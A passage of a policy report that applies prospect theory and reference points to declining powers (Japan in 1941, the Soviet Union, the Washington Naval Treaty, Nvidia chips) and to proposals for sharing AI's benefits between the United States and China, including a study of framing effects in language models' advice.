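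The former prime ministers' advice also suggests that they weighed losses and gains differently. Tojo recalled that one opinion they gave was that Japan must be ready to fight for its existence even if it foresaw defeat, but that fighting merely to uphold its plan for a "Co-prosperity" sphere in East Asia could be dangerous. Tojo gave this account while on trial for his life and arguing that Japan had acted in self-defence. But the decision of 6 September 1941 had already used the same language of self-preservation, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

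Two former prime ministers who were present, Admirals Mitsumasa Yonai and Keisuke Okada, saw the same decline but advised against war even if the talks failed, because fighting would drain Japan's supplies faster. Yonai warned the emperor that Japan might bring on sudden ruin by trying to avoid gradual ruin.

### The Soviet Union under Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when growth had slowed badly and the country lagged far behind the West in computing. The price of oil, the main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. That October he told the Politburo that without an arms agreement, the Soviet Union would be drawn into a race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. His forecast was close to Nagano's, but he used it to argue for concessions. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Soviet forces left Afghanistan two months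 later, and in 1989 Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

A difference in reference points could explain part of the contrast. Under Gorbachev, Soviet doctrine moved from matching all potential enemies to "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough force to defend the country. Against that lower standard, giving up some tanks was not a loss. But a leader who could not afford parity had a strong reason to stop calling it necessary, so the new standard may have resulted from the decision to retrench. Gorbachev also still cared about rank. Shortly before taking office, he said that only a modern economy would let the country enter the next century as a great power.

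Japan and the Soviet Union differed more clearly in their options. Japan expected to run short of fuel within about two years, whereas the Soviet Union produced its own oil and was declining over decades. Soviet nuclear weapons also protected the country from invasion however weak its economy became, so it could retrench without depending on the United States for its survival. Rationalists can explain most of the contrast by these differences, because a nuclear war would have been far too destructive to pass Powell's test and a slow decline left time for bargaining. They have more difficulty explaining how much Gorbachev gave up in 1989 and how little he asked for in return.

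Leaders mattered as well. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko had the same weapons and much the same economy before 1985, and neither retrenched on this scale. In August 1991, several of Gorbachev's ministers tried to seize power to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. On this evidence, the options available to Soviet leaders ruled out the worst gamble, but the choice among the remaining policies depended heavily on who was in charge.

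Gorbachev's caution is also debatable. He reduced Soviet commitments abroad while loosening the Communist Party's control at home, and the Soviet Union dissolved within seven years of his taking office. A prospect theorist could call the domestic reforms a gamble by a leader who saw his position as a loss. Both cases would then fit the theory, but only because the analyst had decided afterwards which policy was the risky one.

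Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often declining powers gamble. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 great powers that had lost rank in economic size since 1870 and found that between 11 and 15 had retrenched in response. Japan's choice was therefore the less common one, which counts against any simple rule that decline makes states reckless.

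Chip controls resemble the oil embargo on Japan in that both deny a trailing power something it cannot quickly make for itself. But oil is used up when it is burned, while chips keep working for years, so the controls slow the growth of China's computing power without reducing what it already has. China also has nuclear weapons. In these respects, its position is closer to the Soviet Union's. If Beijing believed that an American breakthrough would soon make those weapons useless, its position would be closer to Japan's.

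### Firms below their targets

Research on companies offers many more cases than diplomatic history, and their managers often work to explicit targets. The starting point is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which the economist Richard Cyert and the organisation theorist James March argued that a firm looks for new ways of doing things when its results fall below an aspiration level. This is a reference point under another name, and they gave it a formula:

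A(t) = a × A(t − 1) + b × P(t − 1) + c × C(t − 1)

The aspiration level, A, is a single reference point that combines the firm's previous aspiration level, its own performance (P) and the performance of comparable firms (C), using three weights that add up to 1. Suppose a firm aimed for 60 last year and scored 40 while its rivals averaged 80. With equal weights, it would aim for 60 again, because its own poor result and its rivals' success would cancel out.

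Henrich Greve developed this idea into performance feedback theory. In a 1998 study of American radio stations, he treated changing programme format as risky because it could drive away existing listeners. Stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose. The drop was steeper above the aspiration level than below it, so stations far below it were not much more likely to change than those slightly below it.

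Studies of profits suggested the same thing. In 1988 Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas reported that among American firms earning less than their industry's typical return, those with the lowest returns had the most variable results. Among firms above that level, higher returns went with more variability. But Joachim Henkel showed in 2009 that part of this pattern can be a statistical artefact. A few very bad years lower a firm's average profit and make its profits more variable, even if its managers never chose to take more risk.

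Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton predicted nearly the opposite in 1981. Drawing on research about individuals, groups and organisations, they argued that a threat narrows the information people consider and concentrates control at the top. The organisation then falls back on what it already does well. This threat-rigidity effect can help if the danger is familiar, but it harms the organisation when circumstances have changed and the old routine no longer works.

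In 1992, March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two theories. They proposed that decision makers focus on either a target or the point at which the organisation would cease to exist. Those who are below target and focused on it take more risk as the shortfall grows, while those focused on survival take less risk as resources run down. A firm that misses its goals but has plenty of money should therefore experiment, while one with the same shortfall and little money should become more cautious.

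Pino Audia and Greve found support for this in a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders. Performance below the aspiration level made small firms less likely to risk expanding their factories, but did not have that effect on large firms. By analogy, Google or Meta, which can absorb a failure, should be more likely to respond boldly to a missed target than a start-up that depends on its next funding round.

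Attention to survival can also lead to gambles. McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov (2008), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences*, explain why with animals looking for food. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food to live through the night. One feeding ground always provides 8, and another provides 12 or 2 with equal chances. The second is worse on average, but only it gives the animal a chance of surviving. If the first ground always provided 11, the animal should feed there instead.

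This resembles the agent in Chen's model that gambled when the safe move would ruin it. It also suggests asking whether a desperate power's leaders think caution would keep it alive, rather than whether they see a loss. Tojo's government thought it would not, and Gorbachev could be fairly sure that it would.

In this literature, "risk" covers very different actions. Greve's stations changed their programmes, and the shipbuilders built factories. Much of the behaviour that performance feedback theory predicts is extra search, such as more spending on research, which a firm can do without endangering anyone. Evidence that firms search harder when they fall short of a target is weak evidence that an AI company will skip safety tests, and weaker evidence still that a government will sabotage a rival.

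### From individuals to governments

Critics of prospect theory in politics object that it describes individuals, while governments decide through committees, bureaucracies and parties. In Japan, for example, the army mainly wanted to keep its position in China, while the navy was worried about its dwindling fuel. On 12 October the navy minister left the choice between war and further talks to Konoe, who said both carried risk but he had more faith in diplomacy. Tojo replied that he could not persuade the military command unless the foreign minister was confident the talks would succeed. The minutes do not show anyone asking the armed forces for a similar assurance about the war.

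No single person's value function describes that exchange. The procedure made war the default unless diplomacy succeeded by a deadline, which could push a group towards war even if most of its members disliked the gamble. On 30 November the emperor told Tojo he had heard from his brother that the navy wanted to avoid war. The conference that approved war met the next day.

Groups do not necessarily correct individual tendencies, though. In an experiment published in 1993, Glen Whyte found that groups were more likely than individuals to put further money into a failing project. Levi and Whyte's work on 1941 examined a real group. *The origins and function of the reference point* (Whyte and Levi, 1994) had earlier taken the same approach to American decision making in the Cuban missile crisis. These studies make it reasonable to look for reference points in group decisions, but not to assume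 that an effect would be as large in a cabinet as in a laboratory.

McDermott and colleagues suggest that politicians could also use framing to increase support for risky policies, by emphasising threats to survival. The public's sense of loss can then help make a gamble possible, even if the leader does not share it.

### Language models as advisers

If officials or executives consult language models, the models' reactions to framing could influence the advice. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) collected 2,550 decisions from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, all now well behind the frontier. In each scenario, a model chose between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option with the same average result. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score under the gain wording from the average under the loss wording. A positive figure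 means the loss wording increased risk-taking, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Lowest and highest model | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | +1.40 to +1.84 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute, in English | +0.24 to +0.64 | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 | +0.19 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 | −0.03 |
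| Trade route dispute | −0.36 to +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 | −0.51 |

In Payne's results, the border and maritime scenarios produced larger framing effects in the predicted direction than the business and career scenarios did. This is a narrower finding than Payne's summary, which is that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones. The sports scenario, which Payne classed as civilian, had by far the largest effect. The average effect was about 0.38 across all the civilian scenarios and about 0.22 across all the geopolitical ones.

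The sports result may not be purely a framing effect. The game was tied in the gain wording, but in the loss wording the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach that far behind has good reason to try something desperate even without loss aversion, although the boldest option offered could not have closed the gap.

In the geopolitical scenarios, the loss wording mostly moved models from negotiating to matching the opponent's action. They chose full escalation only once in the three English scenarios. When Payne rewrote the choices as pure mathematics, the two models he tested identified the options as equal and showed no framing effect. An official could therefore check whether wording had influenced a model's advice by describing the same options as gains, losses and bare numbers, and comparing the answers.

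## Whether a guaranteed share can become the new reference point

Rewording a choice can change what people compare it with, and an offer might do the same. Suppose a trailing power measures itself against a lead it once hoped to have. If a rival promises it a share of AI's benefits, the trailing power may start to think of that share as its own. Racing would then risk something it already counts on, and loss aversion would make the race less attractive. In the earlier example of a guaranteed 40 or a gamble on 80, the power was most cautious when its reference point was the 40.

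### Why people compare a gamble with the sure amount

Early evidence came from asking about the same preference in two ways. Suppose a woman says that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a sure $40 to her. If an experimenter later offers her a sure $40 and asks what chance of winning $100 would be just as good, she should answer 50%. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people linked questions like these in four experiments and found serious inconsistencies in all four.

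They proposed that people given a fixed sure amount start to compare the gamble with it. The $100 then looks like a gain of $60, and getting nothing looks like a loss of $40. On Tversky and Kahneman's value function, with unweighted probabilities, the woman would now ask for about a 61% chance. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, regret and several other causes, but none could explain the pattern alone.

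Van Osch, van den Hout and Stiggelbout (2006), in *Exploring the reference point in prospect theory*, looked for the reference point more directly by asking 45 healthy people to think aloud while choosing between a sure number of years of life and an even chance of a longer or shorter life. When someone described an outcome as a gain or a loss, the researchers noted what the person had compared it with. People used the sure amount in 61% of cases, the gamble's worse outcome in 22% and its better outcome in 17%.

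The 61% may overstate how readily people adopt a sure amount as their reference point. The sure amount kept changing on the screen as the researchers searched for the point of indifference, so participants had a reason to watch it. Participants also used it to check whether they could reach their goals. One 31-year-old woman remarked that three more years would not be enough to finish her PhD. People were cautious when the outcomes were long, but when all the outcomes were short, they compared more often with the gamble's better outcome and were slightly inclined to gamble.

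In a second study, apparently of the same people, van Osch and Stiggelbout (2007), in *The construction of standard gamble utilities*, made the sure outcome an unpleasant one, a lifetime with rheumatoid arthritis. The gamble offered either perfect health or death within a week. The sure outcome was the reference point in 52% of the relevant remarks, and perfect health was in 45.5%. When people mentioned their goals, they mostly said they could not achieve them.

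So people often take a sure offer as their reference point, as about 30% of the subjects in Baillon and colleagues' study also did, but when the offer is poor they may use the best possible outcome instead. A trailing power that thought its guaranteed share was too small to defend itself with might keep comparing every outcome with victory.

### Contracts and entitlement

A power may also come to regard a share as its own because it signed an agreement. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that a contract agreed in a competitive market determines what each side feels entitled to. People do not resent being denied what the contract rules out. But if the contract leaves a range of outcomes open, each side may hope for the one that suits it best and feel cheated by anything less. A disappointed side then keeps to the letter of the contract but does a worse job, which Hart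 and Moore call shading.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea with students in Zurich. A buyer chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a price range. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. After the auction, the seller had an 80% chance of low costs and a 20% chance of high costs. A fixed price never covered high costs, so there was no trade when costs were high. With a range, the buyer saw the costs and then picked a price. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

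*Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, reports a companion experiment in which a computer replaced the auction and drew the terms at random from the earlier auction results. The table compares the two experiments.

| Outcome | Auction, fixed price | Auction, price range | Random terms, fixed price | Random terms, price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 50.3 |
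| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 | 16.2 | 26.9 |

In the auction experiment, sellers with a fixed price earned a third less than sellers with a range, yet they sabotaged the product much less often. Theories of fairness that look only at how people divide the gains would predict the opposite. Sellers with a range seem to have compared the price they got with the higher price the buyer could have paid. When the researchers lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, sabotage became less common.

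When the terms were random, a fixed price no longer had an advantage. Sellers faced much the same prices as before but provided normal quality only 67% of the time. Fehr and colleagues conclude that people accept a low price as their due because a competitive market has set it, not merely because it is in the contract.

A trailing power might therefore resent an exact share less than a promise of "up to 40%", since the promise encourages it to expect the full 40%. How the two sides arrive at the figure may matter even more. No market sets the terms between the United States and China, so the random version is the closer comparison, and its result is discouraging. Smaller countries that can choose between American and Chinese offers are more like the sellers in the auction. Neither experiment had a buyer who dictated the price, as a leading power might dictate a share.

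States also add informal understandings to their agreements and renegotiate them later, which the students could not do. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later allowed both in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* and still found the central effect. This makes the result a little more relevant to treaties, though the subjects were still trading imaginary goods and had no option comparable to starting an arms race.

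### Dividing ten thousand units

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example that helps show how large a share would have to be. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything, and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Both have log utility, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them.

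The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so a race with a chance p of winning is worth 4p on average. The sure amount that would be equally good is therefore

10^(4p)

At even odds, the race is worth 10², or 100, to each side. Each would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to racing for 10,000, and an equal split would give each 5,000, fifty times that threshold. If the trailing power has only a 10% chance of winning, the race is worth about 2.5 to it, less than the 10 it has today. The leader, with a 90% chance, would want at least 3,981 to give up the race.

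The table extends the example to a trailing power that believes it is owed an equal split. The last column shows how much of the range of mutually acceptable offers falls below 5,000.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the trailing power would accept | Most the leader would give | Portion of the range below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 6,019 | 83% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 3,690 | 100% |
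| 99% | 1.1 | 880 | 100% |

Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 92.5%, it would rather race than give up half, so every offer it would make looks like a loss to a trailing power that expects half. At 90%, dividing the gains from the deal equally would give the trailing power about 3,011, which is three hundred times what it holds today but 40% less than the half it thinks it is owed.

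A trailing power may accept an offer it sees as a loss, because racing looks even worse. Log utility has no reference point, so it cannot show how much the sense of loss matters. The next table therefore uses Tversky and Kahneman's value function to estimate the smallest share that a trailing power with a 10% chance of winning would accept.

| Reference point | Smallest acceptable share | With their probability weights |
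|---|---|---|
| The offer itself | 320 | 730 |
| 10 (today's holding) | 700 | 1,460 |
| 5,000 (an equal split) | 810 | 1,710 |
| 10,000 (winning) | 1,130 | 2,520 |

A power that expected an equal split would still accept about 810 units, or 1,710 with the probability weights. If it treated the offered share as its own, the smallest share it would accept would fall by more than half. A leader with log utility would give up as much as 6,019 units, enough to cover any share in this table. On Forethought's assumptions, then, the reference point affects how much the leader must offer but does not prevent a deal.

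It could prevent one if the leader were less afraid of losing. A leader that cared only about its average result would value its 90% chance at about 9,000 and give up no more than 1,000. With the probability weights, the trailing power would accept 1,000 only if that offer were its reference point.

The choice of curve matters even more than the choice of reference point. With log utility, 2.5 units are enough, but the nearly straight curve that fits students' choices about small sums requires hundreds. No government has revealed which curve better matches how it values control of the future's resources, and a government that thought 1 unit meant destruction would behave differently from what either curve predicts.

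### Japan's 60%

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 guaranteed a share to a trailing power, Japan. Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated war at sea. American planners insisted on 60%, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. The treaty eventually allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty permitted.

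The gap amounted to few ships, but it mattered a great deal to both navies. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Japanese navy calculated that it needed 70% to win a war in the western Pacific, and the American navy's assessment was much the same. Japanese officers therefore had a military reason to object to 60%, apart from any concern about rank.

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the 60%. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* attributes his decision to the cost of the navy and the need to cooperate with the United States. He was in effect comparing the treaty with an unlimited race against a much richer country. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in a treaty that would also shrink the American fleet.

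In return, Katō also obtained a ban on further fortification of certain Pacific islands. The ban made the 60% ratio more useful to Japan, because an American fleet operating near Japan would have weaker bases. 1914-1918-online describes the ban as compensation for the inferior ratio.

Some of the officers with Katō in Washington compared the same share with the 70% in their war plans and protested strongly, but he overruled them. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, one of the treaty's best-known opponents, nevertheless praised the conference to reporters when he came home, so at least some of the resentment may have grown later.

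After Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, the Naval General Staff, which planned for war and wanted a large fleet, began to fight with the Navy Ministry, whose officials favoured keeping to the treaties. In a review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada, the Japan Society reports that the failure to win 70% had alienated much of the navy. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) follows the dispute through to a violent clash inside the navy over the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

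The London terms covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan about 69.75% of the American total, almost exactly the 70% it had wanted in 1922. Japan's share of the most powerful cruisers was lower, at about 60%, and the General Staff was furious that the government had accepted it. If officers had compared only the overall total with 70%, the offer should nearly have satisfied them.

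Over the next few years, the navy raised its demand to full equality. *Return to great power competition* traces its publicity campaign, in which sympathetic journalists first argued for and against the treaties, and the navy then joined in directly from mid-1933. In January 1934 the navy minister told parliament that parity was necessary for defence, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934).

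Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In a statement reported in *Full Security*, the government complained of "our inferior ratio" and asked for the same upper limit for every major navy. Japan's ambassador said the country would scrap half its fleet if the United States and Britain accepted such a limit, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced*. *Denounced by Japan* reported that the decision to withdraw caused "great rejoicings" in Japan.

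The ambassador's offer suggests that Japan cared more about its ratio than about the size of its fleet. But this is weaker evidence of wounded pride than it seems, because a smaller Japanese navy facing an equally small American one would have been safer than a larger navy facing a much larger one. Japan also risked little by making the offer, since it had little reason to expect Washington to agree.

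The other powers refused. *Japan Withdraws* reported that Japan left the follow-up conference in January 1936, blaming their opposition to a common limit. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year, and the United States could then use its larger economy to build freely. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their ratio, the measure that had mattered most to the navy, to fall to about 30% within three years, below the treaty's 60%.

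A guaranteed share kept Japan within limits for about fourteen years, but it did not become the reference point of the officers who later gained control. Their standard rose from 70% to 100% while the treaty share stayed at 60%. Changes in Japanese politics also help explain this. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and governments that had overruled the navy were replaced by ones that would not. Successors can judge a treaty against equality even if the minister who signed it was comparing it with an arms race.

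### Nvidia's second-tier chips

The United States made China a much smaller offer in 2025. In April, Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules, and in July it said it would allow them again. This was a gain for Chinese companies compared with their position in June, but compared with March it only restored something they had lost.

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best chips, "not our second-best stuff, not even our third-best". He said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage companies from buying the chip.

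This is close to a direct test of whether describing an offer differently changes how it is received, because the chip was the same before and after Lutnick spoke. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons for caution. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and Lutnick's openly stated hope that customers would become dependent gave them a practical reason to buy elsewhere. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

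In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far more powerful than the H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep the H200 out, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

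The better offer got a warmer but still guarded answer, even though Lutnick's language played no part in it, which suggests that the insult was at most one reason for the earlier refusal. It also suggests that Chinese companies and their government were using different standards. The companies wanted the chips because they were short of computing power, while officials had to consider whether buying them would prolong China's dependence on them. An offer may therefore change a company's reference point without changing the government's.

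### What would make a share stick

In both cases, some people on the receiving side resented the offer even though it was better than nothing. The experiments and Forethought's example help explain why and suggest what a more durable offer would need.

A guaranteed share would have to be large enough for the recipient to pursue its main goals. A state's most basic goal is defence, and Katō's fortification clause shows that the leading power can improve a share without increasing it. It could give up a weapon or a base that makes the smaller share dangerous. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) recommends something similar for AI: that the United States reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's authority. The paper proposes reassurance and joint safety rules but no share of AI's benefits. Still, a government that expected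 to survive in second place would accept that position in return for a smaller share.

Waiting usually shrinks the gains from a deal. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. In Forethought's example, the gains from a deal today are 8,409 units, measured as what is left after each side gets enough to prefer the deal to racing. Next year they would be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. Forethought shows that waiting lowers the average gains for any starting odds, provided both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally. The leader may be tempted to wait for a stronger position, but the trailing power can offer it a larger share of today's gains to settle now.

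Delay can also make a deal harder to reach because reference points may adjust slowly. If the odds are even this year, the two sides might discuss an equal split. If the leader then pulled ahead, it would immediately offer less, but the trailing power's idea of a fair share could take years to fall. Evidence that people adapt more slowly to losses than to gains offers some support for this, though it comes from stock prices and shows only a moderate difference.

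The share also has to be certain, because any real chance of a broken promise lowers the recipient's security level. Suppose a trailing power thinks it has a 95% chance of receiving the promised 40 and a 5% chance of getting nothing. Its security level is then zero, because neither the promise nor the gamble guarantees anything more. With unweighted probabilities, it would need a 52% chance of winning to gamble on 80, compared with 69% when the 40 was certain. Most of this drop comes from the change in reference point, and only about three percentage points come from the doubt about the promise.

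The leader could restore some of the effect by handing over part of the share at the start. If it delivered 15 of the 40 in a form it could not take back, the security level would be 15, and the power would need a 64% chance before it preferred to gamble. This calculation applies the rule strictly, but people might treat a very likely 40 as if it were certain. None of these experiments tested a promise that someone might break.

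An agreement should also avoid publicizing which side ranks lower. The 5:5:3 ratio made it obvious to every Japanese newspaper reader that Japan ranked third, and Lutnick similarly publicized China's lower rank when he discussed the H20. Promising a fixed amount of computing power would be less humiliating, but the promise would lose value as the leader advanced, while a fixed fraction would make the lower rank permanent. Japan's proposed common limit avoided this problem, since countries can share a limit without all reaching it. A limit on the largest AI training runs could work the same way, applying the same rules to both sides even though they would have different amounts of computing power. But the leader would have to accept a rule that let its rival catch up, and Britain and the United States refused to accept such a rule for Japan.

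Finally, the trailing power is more likely to accept terms that it helped to write. This is partly an inference from the Zurich experiments, where sellers resented low prices that no market had set. The American delegation had announced the ratio on the conference's opening day, and Katō could defend it at home only by pointing to a concession he had won. If Beijing proposed a share itself, Chinese leaders could present the result as a Chinese achievement and would be more embarrassed to abandon it.

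### Current proposals

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits meet some of these conditions by giving up others. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade such benefits for cooperation, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, and could include money, medical technology, supervised access to AI models, or a seat on a committee that evaluates them. Power-sharing, such as a vote on how the most advanced models are used, strengthens the recipient relative to the giver.

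The essay concedes that benefits may not be enough to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because China could fear that the United States would keep the results once China had given up its own programme. In this report's terms, a benefit that leaves the recipient just as weak does not raise its security level much. According to the essay, benefits are more likely to work in attracting allies to a coalition with common safety rules, where members have less to fear from the leader.

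Several of its suggestions would make a share easier for the leader to give. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, or provide them through its own servers so that it could cut off access at any time. These precautions make sense for technology that could help build weapons, but they would leave the recipient with nothing it could be sure of keeping.

*Before parity* suggests a more specific offer involving Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws when the company announced it in the spring of 2026. In exchange for Chinese restraint, a negotiated list of important Chinese firms could use Mythos to check their own code. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a cap would limit the firms' use of the model. Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions.

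The essay also proposes a rule that would apply equally to both countries. If either developed a model well beyond the existing frontier, it would give others time to strengthen their defences, and China would promise the same restraint if it ever took the lead. China might one day benefit from this rule, whereas accepting the offer of Mythos would mean accepting a place below America's allies.

| Proposal | What the trailing power would get | Could the leader take it back? | Would the lower rank be visible? |
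|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's equal split | Half of future resources | Yes, unless enforcement works | No |
| Mythos access in *Before parity* | Security tests for selected firms | Yes, at any time | Yes, next to allies |
| Older models in *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Models one to three generations behind | Yes, if they run on the leader's servers | Yes |
| A joint laboratory, as Goldstein and Salib propose | A part in developing frontier AI | With more difficulty | Depends on who runs it |

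The equal split and the joint laboratory do best on rank and size, but they also require the largest concessions from the leader. By Forethought's own numbers, a leader with a 95% chance of winning would refuse to give up half. It is easier to imagine an American government making the more modest offers, but like the H20, they would give China something useful that is plainly not the best.

### Enforcing a promise to a weaker power

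Each of these proposals faces the commitment problem, because a leader that becomes strong enough can stop paying. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists the usual remedies. A government can build a record of keeping smaller promises, allow international inspectors, proceed in reversible steps, sign treaties, and place something valuable in escrow with a third party, who would hand it over if the government broke its word. The essay warns that all of these could fail near the end of a race, when the leader might be able to ignore sanctions and even nuclear threats.

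Forethought considers whether the two powers could still grow in step at that point, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. This would require that each could see what the other was doing, that no single violation could be decisive, and that both cared enough about the future. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar conditions. One treaty limited missile defences so that neither side could attack without fearing retaliation. AI makes monitoring harder because a country may be able to develop a decisive technology in secret.

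A shorter agreement would require less trust. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a trailing power that thought it would be weaker by the review would expect worse terms, and both sides might race to improve their position beforehand. A temporary share also sets a date on which the recipient could lose what it has come to regard as its own.

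More ambitious proposals would have AI enforce the agreement. Each country could install systems that would damage its own capabilities if it broke the agreement, or the two could build a joint force under AI control to punish violations. They could also merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, until neither could easily manage alone. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. It accepts that leaders may find such methods too strange to trust, and each country would still have to verify that the other's systems worked as claimed.

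If a share becomes the recipient's reference point, taking it away becomes more dangerous. A country whose hospitals, companies and army relied on a rival's models would experience a sudden cutoff as a heavy loss, and might be tempted to gamble on restoring access. The threat of a cutoff gives the leader leverage, but it also gives the recipient a reason to keep an independent AI programme running, as Chinese officials did when they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips.
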